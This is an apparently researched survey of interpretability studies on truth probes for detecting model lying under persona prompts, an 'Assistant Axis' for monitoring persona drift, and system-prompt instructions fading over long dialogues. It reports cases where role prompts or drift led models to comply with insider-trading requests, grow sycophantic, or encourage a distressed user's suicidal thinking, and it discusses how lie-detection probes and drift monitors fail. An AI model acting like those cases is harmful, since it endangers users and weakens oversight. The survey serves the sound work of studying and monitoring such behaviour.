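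### Why both answers need the same prompt

Von Klinski and colleagues tested falsehoods that the models wrote themselves. Their 15 personas include a flat-earther, an astronomer who follows Ptolemy and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the default assistant and once as the persona, giving 8,916 responses. The researchers kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly and the persona answered wrongly.

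In this collection, every true answer follows "You are a helpful assistant" and every false one follows a persona prompt. A probe that only recognised the prompt would get a perfect score. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the persona prompt, so that a probe could not identify the true one from the prompt alone.

The shared prompt can also make a true statement both unlikely and disobedient, as "You are a staunch flat-earther" does for the statement that the Earth is round. A probe could fail here because it tracks a confounder, a feature that normally accompanies truth, such as likelihood or obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues' three tests each set truth against one confounder: likelihood, persona belief or compliance with a formatting instruction. The likelihood test is a 17-round quiz that awards points for wrong answers. By the last round, the wrong answer was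 more likely than the right one in every test example.

The researchers evaluated eight earlier probes and a chat-format version of one of them. The table gives AUCs on Llama.

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Simple statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
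| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" asked after a reply | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
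| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Compliance was the hardest case for the earlier probes. All but one ranked the wrong answers above the correct ones, and the remaining probe had an AUC of 0 on persona belief.

The "Did you lie?" probe, which Cooney introduced, shows why the shared prompt matters. Its AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.328. A flat-earther who has just said that the Earth is round might well admit to lying, so the probe may have detected what the character would consider a lie. When both answers followed the default assistant prompt instead, the AUC was 0.991, so the presence of text that the model would not have written does not fully explain the failure.

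Jayabahu gives a formula for the weakness of probes trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive. Suppose the two instructions are equally common, and the model lies at rate *d_h* under the honest one and *d_d* under the deceptive one. In cases where the deceptive instruction calls for a false answer, the label "the instruction was deceptive" matches "the model lied" at the rate

½ · [(1 − d_h) + d_d]

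If the model always obeys, *d_h* is 0, *d_d* is 1 and the rate is 1. The two labels are then identical, so no amount of such data can show which one the probe has learned.

### A probe trained against obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, in both affirmative and negated forms, and on questions paired with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, a system prompt instructs the model to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both possible replies and label "Yes" as true, although it violates the system prompt and is an unlikely reply.

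The likelihood and compliance scores are therefore not very surprising, because the training data already separated truth from both. The persona results are better evidence, because the training data contained no characters with false beliefs.

The choice of token also mattered. The new probe reads the marker that ends the assistant's reply. Moving the plain-text probe from the last token of the statement to this marker raised its AUC with the shared prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. Putting the training statements in chat format changed the AUC only slightly, to 0.885, and adding the questions with forced wrong answers raised it to 0.976.

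With the shared prompt, the new probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. It did worst on fictional characters, scoring as low as 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a Harry Potter wizard. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder datasets but only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt.

### The apparent conflict with the dialogues

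Lampinen and colleagues trained their main probe partly on opposite-day examples, yet its readings for topic questions reversed in long dialogues. Several differences between the three studies could explain the disagreement.

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Von Klinski and colleagues (new probe) | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the claim | User | Assistant | Assistant |
| Token read | End of the statement | End-of-reply marker | "Yes" or "No" |
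| Earlier context | Persona prompt or biography | One persona prompt | Many turns in the role |
| Probe training | Plain statements | Statements and forced wrong answers | Questions, with and without opposite day |
| Truth reading | Small change | Ranking mostly correct | Ranking reversed on topic |

Who makes the claim is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Von Klinski and colleagues also used assistant replies, and Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results after moving their statements into the assistant's reply.

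Token position is a more plausible explanation, given how much the end-of-reply marker helped on Llama. A "Yes" or "No" token could also carry information about whether the model will stand by its answer. Tran describes a study of Gemma models by Kumaran in which a hidden state after the answer encoded whether the model would later give that answer to a user or abstain. A probe that picked up this signal would seem to track truth until the model began to stand by false answers.

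The number of turns may matter because of what they contain. Von Klinski and colleagues' persona prompts name a character but do not state its views on the facts in question. In the chakra dialogue, the assistant argues for such views over many messages, which gives the model much more evidence about its role. Wrong answers over many turns are not enough, though. In the 17-round likelihood quiz, the new probe still scored 1.000 on Gemma 3 27B, the model behind most of Lampinen and colleagues' results. However, the quiz states the right answer before each reply, and a player can give wrong answers for points without believing them.

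The evidence on probe training supports both explanations. On Gemma 3 27B, the probe trained on simple statements in chat format had an AUC of 0.000 on the persona-belief dataset, meaning it always ranked the character's answer above the true one. An ordinary truth probe on this model can therefore track the character's answers instead of the truth. The new probe scored 0.999 on the same data. Its forced wrong answers closely resemble Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day examples, so their probe might have been similarly robust. If it was, the reversal would reflect a real change in the representation.

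The choice of questions could also contribute. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions that the default assistant got wrong, while Gemma got some of the chakra and consciousness questions wrong before the dialogues began. A conversation may more easily change an answer in which the model had low confidence from the start.

The most likely explanations seem to be the content of the many turns and the training of the probe. To tell them apart, researchers could use Gemma 3 27B and chakra questions that it always answers correctly in an empty prompt. They would fit probes on both studies' training data, at both the answer token and the end-of-reply marker, and then freeze them. They would then use these probes to score the same true and false answers in an empty prompt, after a one-line prompt to play a chakra healer, and in the full dialogue.

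If only the probes fitted on Lampinen and colleagues' data reversed after the dialogue, those probes would be misleading. If only the readings at the answer token reversed, token position would be the cause. If all the probes reversed after the dialogue but not after the one-line prompt, the dialogue would probably have changed the representation of the answers.

Even that last result would not show that the model had lost the true answers. Jayabahu warns against inferring this from a below-chance reading and recommends reporting refitted probes beside the frozen one. Here, the refitted probe would need training on dialogues about other subjects, with characters who are right about some things and wrong about others. If it ranked the true chakra answers above the false ones, the model would still represent its default belief, but along another direction.

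### Whether a probe can measure belief at all

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) doubt that better training data can solve the problem. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, they point out that a probe learns the researchers' labels, and that researchers can label only claims whose truth is clear to them. For these claims, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed, easy to check online, or believed by a particular person. Researchers can rule out some of these properties, but not all of them.

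They also had evidence that this happens in practice. Their probes on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters classified scientific statements with 81% to 83% accuracy, but scored only 37% to 41% on negated versions. Adding the original scientific statements, plus negated statements on another subject, to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to only 53% to 60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection is that even a probe that was always right could be extracting information from hidden states that the model never uses as a judgement of truth. Someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market could forecast prices accurately by reversing his predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or use them to buy shares. They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding: the activations must carry information about truth, the model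 must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to be wrong.

Disagreement between a probe and a model's answers is also weak evidence of lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two early models. The probes were more accurate, but mostly because their confidence better matched their accuracy. On two of three datasets, the probe and the model rarely contradicted each other with high confidence. Role-play data differ because the researchers select cases where the character flatly contradicts an answer that the assistant otherwise gives.

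One reply is to define belief by what a model does. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as the default belief if the ordinary assistant consistently gives it when it has no incentive to lie. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for probe readings together with behavioural tests. These definitions let researchers run the experiments without settling what a belief is. But a test based on what the assistant openly says can't confirm that a probe would find a belief the assistant never expresses.

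Levinstein and Herrmann do not conclude that models lack beliefs. A system trained to predict text may still track truth because doing so improves its predictions, just as evolution produced animals that track some truths although it selected only for reproduction. Their follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), treats belief as a matter of degree and proposes four criteria: accuracy, coherence (including under negation), uniformity across subjects, and use by the model.

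By these standards, the new probe does well on accuracy and was trained to handle negation, but von Klinski and colleagues did not test whether the models use its direction. A direction whose ranking reverses on the topic of a conversation is not uniform, at least as a measure of the default belief. That direction could still represent what the character believes if the model used it to choose replies.

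## Persona directions followed through simulated conversations

If truth readings change with the role a model is playing, it would help to measure the role directly. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) fitted a direction that runs from role-playing to the default assistant in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), then tracked each model's position along it through simulated conversations. In some kinds of conversation, the models moved well towards the role-playing end. It is less clear whether this movement built up over the turns or was a response to the user's latest message.

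### Building the axis

The researchers started with 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive, and five system prompts for each. Under each prompt, the target model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 responses per role. A language model then judged whether the target model had played the role fully in each response, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or not played it.

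For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the hidden states, usually from the middle layer, over all the tokens of the fully role-playing responses. They averaged the partly role-playing responses separately in the same way, and dropped any group with fewer than ten responses. Each average is a role vector, and each model had 377 to 463 of them.

The researchers then ran a principal component analysis on these vectors and called the result persona space. Four components captured 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component had bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The order of the roles along it was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 for every pair of models. Later components were less similar across models. On the second, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but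 below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them.

Each model also answered the questions as itself, and the average of these responses lay close to one end of the first component. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1, it was only 0.03 from the end. On the next nine components, it was at least 0.27 from either end. This suggested a simpler definition:

Assistant Axis = average default response − average of the fully role-playing vectors

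A reply's position is its average hidden state projected onto this axis. This projection is like a probe's score without the constant. A high value means the reply resembles the default assistant. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in all three models.

On 18,777 assistant replies from a chat dataset, persona space explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation in hidden states, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies.

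### Four kinds of conversation

Three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, played the user in conversations with the target models. The researchers invented five users for each of four domains, and Kimi K2 wrote 20 topics for each user. Each pairing of a target model with a model playing the user produced 100 conversations per domain, and all the pairings together produced 3,600. The conversations ran for up to 15 turns, and the target models had no system prompt.

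| Domain | Example of a user | Position on the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | A student whose physics simulation accepts every step | Stays near the assistant end |
| Writing | A magazine editor cutting repeated phrases before a deadline | Mostly stays near the assistant end, with some drift in Gemma |
| Therapy-like | A graduate student who feels paralysed by minor criticism | Moves away |
| Philosophy of AI | An artist who speculates about concepts only an AI could grasp | Moves away, furthest of all in Llama |

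The therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved away from the assistant end with all three target models and all three simulated users. The coding conversations ran for a similar number of turns without much movement, so the number of turns alone cannot explain the drift. But these were short chats, and *ContextEcho* (2026) found persona drift in the text of much longer coding sessions.

The published curves are averages over up to 100 conversations, which can hide how individual conversations behave. Suppose ten conversations each drop suddenly from 10 to 0, one at turn 2, another at turn 3, and so on up to turn 11. Their average falls by 1 per turn, although no conversation drifted gradually. The averages at later turns also include only the conversations that lasted that long, so the mix of conversations can change along the curve.

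The simulated users are another weakness. They were told to imitate a human seeking help, but also that the purpose of the exercise was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model. This was true in all four domains, so it does not by itself explain the differences between them. It could still make the drift larger or more frequent than with ordinary users, especially in open-ended conversations, which leave more room for provocation.

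People read all the transcripts to check that they sounded natural, but a model may still be a poor substitute for a human user. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) found that a direction for the user's role mostly pointed away from assistant traits such as being accommodating, rational and cooperative, so a model playing a user may have to depart from its default character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) links persona drift to recurring patterns that models can fall into when no human takes part. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of simulated users and suggest repeating the experiment with people.

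### Accumulated drift or an immediate response

To find out what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages for each target model into embeddings, vectors that summarise each message's meaning. A regression on these embeddings alone predicted the position of the model's next reply with an R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.53 and 0.77. A second regression, which predicted the change from the previous reply's position, had an R² of only 0.10.

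Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the models near the assistant end of the persona direction. The models were farthest from that end after messages that pressed them to reflect on how they worked, demanded descriptions of their experience, asked for a particular authorial voice or revealed emotional vulnerability.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on its earlier position. The two regressions do not establish this, because a simple example with no accumulation and one with steady accumulation can give similar numbers.

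In the first example, each reply responds only to the latest message. The conversation's subject contributes a variance of 9 to the position, the particular message contributes 1, and factors the message does not predict contribute 4. Because the subject can be inferred from the message, the message explains 10/14 of the variance in position, or 71%. The subject cancels out of the change between two replies, leaving a variance of 2 from the two messages and 8 from the unpredictable factors. The latest message explains only its own contribution of 1, or 10% of the variance in the change.

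In the second example, half of the conversations fall by 0.6 every turn whatever the user writes, and the other half stay level. The position of each reply again varies unpredictably, with a variance of 4. After ten turns, the two groups are 6 apart, so the variance between them is 9. A message that reveals which group its conversation belongs to then explains 9/13 of the variance in position, but almost none of the variance in the change over a single turn.

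| | Position explained | Change explained |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 53% to 77% | 10% |
| Immediate response | 71% | 10% |
| Steady accumulation, after ten turns | 69% | 1% |

The measurements count against a stronger kind of accumulation, in which each message shifts the model by an amount that depends on its content and the shifts add up. In that case, the latest message should predict the change in position well. A slow, steady drift remains possible. Adding the previous position to the regression would help show whether the model's history predicts anything that the latest message does not. Even then, the effects of the history and the latest message would be hard to separate, because the simulated user writes each message in response to the conversation so far.

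A better control would send the same message early and late in a conversation. Researchers could copy a therapy-like conversation after its first and fourteenth turns and add the same request for a packing list to each copy. If the two replies had the same position, the earlier low readings would have come from the messages just before them. If the later reply were further from the assistant end, the conversation would have had a cumulative effect. Repeating the test with coding conversations would show how much of the difference came from length alone.

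The test should also include a version that uses the same prewritten reply each time. The axis reading is an average over the reply's tokens, so a poetic reply could score low because of its wording. Keeping the reply fixed would show whether the earlier conversation changes how the model represents the same words.

One of Lu and colleagues' case studies comes close to the first version. The conversation opened with an instruction for Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen's position started far from the assistant end. Questions about the character's background moved it further away, while requests for explanations moved it back. Qwen had consistently complied with the earlier harmful requests, but after several explanations its position was back in the assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

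This recovery shows that movement along the axis is reversible and depends heavily on the type of request. But it took more than one ordinary question, which suggests that the earlier turns still had some influence. Qwen also complied in the other half of the runs, so the role could still affect its behaviour even when its position on the axis was normal. These conclusions are tentative because they come from a single conversation with different questions at each turn.

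### Sudden and gradual changes in two smaller models

How persona features change during a conversation may differ between models. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that are active when a model plays a character or tells a story but mostly inactive when it answers as the assistant. They followed one such feature in Gemma-3-4B and one in Llama-3.1-8B over ten turns. A model playing the user began 12 conversations with strong emotion and kept up that tone, and another 12 began with neutral messages.

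In Gemma, the feature became active in the first emotional reply and stayed roughly constant, averaging 72% of its role-play level. In Llama, it was zero on the first turn, reached the role-play average by the fourth and then levelled off. The feature stayed close to zero in both models' neutral conversations.

Gemma responded immediately partly because Danilov and colleagues chose openings that had already activated the feature in that model. Llama's rise is more informative. They read its feature at the boundary before each reply, so the wording of that reply could not have caused the reading. However, the rise may have occurred because the simulated user's messages became more dramatic or because Llama imitated its own earlier replies. Both would be effects of the conversation, but only the second would come from the model's own text. Danilov and colleagues describe the experiment as a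 small pilot, and it followed single features rather than the Assistant Axis, although they suspect the two are related.

### Position and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model far from the assistant end is more likely to give harmful answers. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns. After each opening, they asked 440 harmful questions, each in a separate conversation, and measured how often the model gave a harmful answer.

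Harmful answers followed more often the further the opening reply was from the assistant end. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation between openings. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

A low position on the axis does not make an answer harmful, though. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Suppose the first coordinate is position on the axis and the second is malice, with the angel at (−3, −4) and the demon at (−3, 4). Both would score −3 on the axis because the score depends only on the first coordinate.

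Other role vectors also affect behaviour in different ways. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) added several of them to Gemma 2 27B's hidden states and measured sycophancy. The baseline rate was 59.7%, and the sceptic's vector lowered it by 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than a vector designed to reduce sycophancy. The peacekeeper's vector had no clear effect. Knowing that a model has left its default role is therefore of limited use without knowing which role it has moved towards.

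The harmfulness test also used role prompts to move the models in a single turn, so it does not show that gradual movement over a conversation has the same effect. The case studies are closer to that situation. In one, Llama's position fell slowly as a simulated user became more isolated and distressed, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thinking. Llama responded more appropriately when the researchers used activation capping to keep its position from falling. This supports a causal role for the direction, but the fall in position was not the only change, because the user's messages had also become more dangerous.

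### Role or style

The axis may partly measure writing style as well as persona. Default answers tend to be explanatory, while personas such as bards and ghosts use more literary language. A coding conversation consists mostly of explanations and a philosophical one may invite metaphor, so their positions on the axis could differ even if the model still represents itself as the assistant in both. The low positions after requests for a particular authorial voice are a reason for this concern, because an assistant can write an ironic paragraph for a client without taking on another persona.

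A comparison with Gemma's base version, which had no chat training, illustrates the same concern. Lu and colleagues had the base model read the chat model's role-play responses and repeated the analysis. The two models' first components had a cosine similarity of 0.93. They take this as evidence that the axes of persona space exist before chat training. It also shows that reading text in a character's voice is enough to produce nearly the same component, even if the model is not generating that text in character.

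Evidence from the Jacobian lens, which links hidden-state directions to words, is similarly ambiguous. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) fitted an Assistant Axis in Qwen3-32B for each of 31 languages. In 26 of them, the first word the lens selected for the assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies". Chinese literary terms dominated the other end. Yoo and colleagues take the assistance-related words as a sign that most of the axes still represent the assistant, but a direction that separated practical advice from literary prose could give the same result.

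Steering experiments suggest that the direction affects both identity and style. When Lu and colleagues steered the models away from the assistant end, the models became more willing to drop their identity as an AI. Qwen, told to act as an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering also produced theatrical, mystical prose in Llama and Gemma. To separate identity from style in conversations, researchers could compare plain software installation instructions from a model playing a pirate with a poem that the model writes on request as the assistant.

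### Vectors for single traits

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, each measure one character trait. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows their approach, using system prompts that encourage a trait or its opposite and asking the model 20 questions under each. It keeps the responses that a judge rates as coherent and clearly showing the intended trait, then subtracts one group's average hidden state from the other's.

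Lu and colleagues built similar vectors for 240 traits. In Qwen, traits such as transparent, grounded and flexible pointed towards the assistant end of the axis, while enigmatic, subversive and dramatic pointed away from it. A conversation could therefore lower a model's position on the axis by making it more dramatic without making it more subversive. Tracking each trait turn by turn would show which ones changed, but the conversation experiment tracked only the Assistant Axis and the first component of persona space.

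The early jump in the wellbeing and impulsivity readings in *Don't Ask* looks more like a response to entering a conversation than steady drift. But those readings came from different models and probes, so they provide little evidence about the therapy-like conversations.

### A fixed axis in a changing conversation

All of the conversation results use a fixed axis, which Lu and colleagues fitted on single answers to single questions and did not refit on replies from late in a conversation. A fall in position along this axis could therefore mean that the model had moved towards role-playing, that the conversation had added an offset to every hidden state, or that the direction separating the assistant from other roles had rotated. Position was stable in the coding conversations, so an offset that depends only on the number of turns is unlikely, but therapy-like conversations could still produce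 one through their vocabulary or tone.

A persona axis can change substantially with the language. Yoo and colleagues' English axis, built from only 30 roles and 50 questions, closely matched the original (cosine similarity 0.964). The axes for the other 30 languages had similarities to English ranging from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, an angle of about 68 degrees. Two separate Swahili runs produced axes with a similarity of 0.886, so noise in the fitting explains only a small part of the difference. A language model did all the translation, and no human checked it.

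The default assistant was also lower on the English axis in every other language than in English. Its average fell below the threshold at which Lu and colleagues' method intervenes, even though the model had not been told to play a role. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, presents monitoring the axis as a way to detect when models begin to drift. A monitor that uses an English axis and threshold could wrongly flag an ordinary reply in Swahili as a departure from the assistant persona.

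A persona axis may still work late in a conversation even if an axis refitted at that point has a different direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in training had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet could already steer the finished model effectively. Researchers would therefore need to test the original axis late in a conversation as well as measure its angle to the refitted one.

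They could do this by branching a therapy-like conversation at its last turn, then instructing the model to answer as itself in some branches and to play one of the original roles in others. Comparing the frozen axis with one refitted on these branches would reveal an offset or a rotation. If the frozen axis still worked and only the default replies had moved towards the role-playing group, the case for a real change of persona would be much stronger.

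## Fading instructions: attention and hidden-state measurements

Lu and colleagues simulated conversations without a system prompt, so their results don't show whether models keep following one. Developers often use the system prompt to give an instruction, such as "Always reply in French", that they expect the model to follow throughout the conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that Meta's LLaMA-2-chat-70B drifted away from such instructions within eight turns. They suspected that the model's attention to its system prompt was declining. Later work confirms this decline, but it is much less clear that it causes the drift.

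### Two chatbots in conversation

Li and colleagues had two copies of the same model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. They wrote 100 system prompts covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember. Each prompt came with a test question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the instruction to speak French, the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

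To test the fifth turn, the researchers replaced the user's fifth message with the test question and generated a new answer. The question never became part of the conversation, so testing one turn could not affect the next.

LLaMA-2's average score across 200 conversations fell gradually. The model also began to follow the other chatbot's system prompt, which it had never seen, apparently by imitating that chatbot's messages. Fading attention to its own prompt would not by itself explain this. The drift also appeared when the other chatbot had no system prompt, so it did not depend on a competing instruction. GPT-3.5 followed its instructions better, but its score still dropped by 10%.

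### Attention between and within turns

Li and colleagues measured attention to the system prompt by adding up the weights that an attention head gave to all the prompt's tokens. They show the results for one head in layer 24 of LLaMA-2-7B over 12 conversations. The prompt's share of attention stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next reply.

Simple dilution does not predict these steps, because under uniform attention, 200 tokens of the model's own text would lower the prompt's share as much as 200 tokens from the user. Li and colleagues therefore propose a geometric explanation based on convex cones. A convex cone is a set of vectors that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. For example, the two-dimensional vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) generate a cone that covers all directions from 0 to 45 degrees.

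Suppose the system prompt's vectors lie in such a cone, and the matrices that attention applies to them never move a vector out of it. Attention adds vectors with positive weights, so the vectors for everything the model writes stay in the cone too. A user's token can have a vector outside the cone. Adding (−1, 1) widens the cone in the example to 135 degrees, and the prompt's original region becomes a smaller part of it.

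This explains why the two speakers' text might have different effects, but it is only loosely connected to attention. The proof leaves out normalisation and feed-forward steps, and the size of a cone does not determine how much attention its members receive. One result guarantees that random user tokens will almost certainly widen the cone to the whole space, but the guarantee applies only after about four times as many tokens as a hidden state has dimensions. For LLaMA-2-7B that is over 16,000 tokens, four times its maximum context.

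Later measurements also show that attention to early text declines. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) reports that attention to any single earlier turn falls as a dialogue grows. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Xiang found that attention to the prompt fell roughly in proportion to 1/t over 2,048 tokens, with swings of about 30% around that trend. Xiang used continuous text with no change of speaker, so this result does not contradict the stepwise decline in LLaMA-2.

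Li and colleagues say only that drift and declining attention occur together. They measured the two in models of different sizes, which weakens the evidence for a connection. Xiang's finding that attention weights do not accurately reflect a prompt's influence on later hidden states weakens it further.

### Forcing more attention to the prompt

If lost attention to the system prompt causes the drift, restoring that attention should reduce it. Li and colleagues' method, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^*k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and scales down the weights on all other tokens so that the total is still 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%.

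Split-softmax made LLaMA-2-chat-70B follow its instructions better but lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Stronger settings increased both effects. At the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax did at least as well as two alternatives. The first, repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, uses up context but worked better in later turns. The second, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. It helped mainly in the first turn. The comparison used only five system prompts, in 20 pairings.

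Xiang tested a similar remedy by raising the attention logits of the prompt's tokens. When Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was told to answer only in French, this raised the share of its 2,048-token outputs that were entirely in French from 31% to 94%. Xiang also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter version in eight-turn conversations where the user wrote in English. Without a boost, the model stayed in French throughout 78% of the conversations. A boost that grew with the context raised this to 84% or 91%, depending on its strength, and constant boosts with the same average raised it to 84% or 88%. With 32 conversations per condition, these differences could be due to chance.

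Xiang found no clear advantage for the growing boost over the constant one. If the drift came specifically from dilution, the growing boost should have worked better, because it offsets the decline as it happens. Extra attention to an instruction seems to help whether or not a loss of attention caused the problem. It can also make a model talk about the instruction itself. In long single replies, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did this in the second half of 56% to 69% of outputs, up from 19%.

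### Distance and entropy as warning signs

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, combine attention with two other signals to detect deterioration while a model writes. "Fatigue" is only an analogy, as they point out. At each generated token, they record the last layer's attention to the start of the prompt, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, and the distance

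D_t = ‖h_t − h_0‖

where *h_t* is the current hidden state and *h_0* is the hidden state of the last prompt token. Low entropy means that the model is nearly certain of the next token, as it often is when repeating itself. They convert each signal to a penalty between 0 and 1 and combine them:

fatigue index = 0.40 × attention penalty + 0.35 × entropy penalty + 0.25 × distance penalty

Marwah and colleagues' main tests used answers of up to 120 tokens from OPT-2.7B, an older Meta model. On one set of questions, they measured how well the index and each of its signals identified the most repetitive quarter of answers. The AUC was 0.976 for the index, 0.954 for entropy alone and 0.929 for distance alone. It was 0.307 for falling attention, so repetitive answers tended to have more attention on the prompt, the opposite of the assumption behind the index. Attention still has the largest weight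 because they consider it the signal closest to following instructions, but these tests did not measure whether the model followed instructions.

The index is also better at detecting repetition than at predicting it. Its correlation with repetition was 0.82 to 0.86 over whole answers, but only 0.38 to 0.43 when calculated from the first 20 tokens. Repetitive text tends to have low entropy, which explains part of the stronger correlation. Marwah and colleagues state that the index covers departures from an instruction only when they take the form of repetition.

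The raw distance a hidden state moves is especially weak evidence that an instruction is fading, because a harmless change of topic can move the state further than a failure to follow the instruction. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state represents the instruction to write in French and the second represents the topic, and the state is at (2, 0) when the prompt ends. If the conversation moves from cooking to football, still in French, the state might move to (2, 10), a distance of 10. If the model switches to English but stays on cooking, the state might move to (−2, 0), a distance of 4.

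Marwah and colleagues' own results show a similar mismatch. They compared nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Distance grew at about the same rate in most of them, but the larger models stayed more coherent. The average index also jumped within the first five generated tokens, much too early for an instruction to have faded. A better measure compares hidden states after two different instructions followed by identical text, as Xiang did with pairs of prompts, because a change of topic affects both equally.

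### Directions for following an instruction

A linear probe could detect only the information relevant to the instruction, regardless of topic. In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that predicts whether a model's response will comply with an instruction in its prompt. Their probes had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of instruction, but only 0.50 to 0.56, close to chance, on new types of instruction. Probing midway through a response also gave near-chance results.

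Heo and colleagues found that the direction was related more closely to the wording of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task or instruction, so it does not seem to represent obedience in general. A probe fitted on length limits, for example, might be no use for checking whether a model is still keeping to a persona. A follow-up, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025), found that internal states helped somewhat in estimating a model's errors but were inadequate in more complex cases.

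*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave models two conflicting instructions and used the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict which one they would follow. The best probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.97, 17 points above a baseline using only surface features of the prompt.

No study appears to have followed any of these directions through a long dialogue. Heo and colleagues tested single exchanges, so their results do not show whether a probe that works in the first turn still works in the twentieth. A compliance probe predicts whether the model will obey. Even if it still worked in later turns, it would not explain a failure, because its score should fall whatever the reason for disobeying. Explaining the failure also requires a probe for the instruction's content, such as whether the prompt asked for French or German.

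### Unreadable, unused or outweighed

An instruction could lose its influence on a model's reply in three ways. The hidden states at the reply's tokens may no longer contain the instruction. They may contain it without the model using it. Or the model may use it, but newer text that favors a different reply may have more influence.

An instruction that is outweighed is easy to confuse with one that is unused. Suppose an instruction to reply in French adds 3 to the log odds of a French reply, while a long conversation in English subtracts 5. The total is −2, a probability of 12%, so the model usually answers in English. Removing the instruction would lower the log odds to −5, or 0.7%, so the model is still using the instruction even though the conversation outweighs it. If the instruction were unused, removing it would make no difference.

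| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No longer readable | Put different instructions before identical text and refit probes on late hidden states to tell them apart | Linear and nonlinear probes are at chance in every layer |
| Readable but unused | Remove the direction that carries the instruction from late hidden states | Probes could read the instruction, but removing it does not change the replies |
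| Outweighed by newer text | Keep the instruction and the length fixed, and replace recent messages with neutral ones | The model obeys again |

Xiang's experiments come closest to the first test. In a trained Qwen2.5 model, a linear classifier could no longer detect a one-character change to the prompt after 512 tokens of identical text. But an instruction is a much larger change than one character, and the model had no chat training.

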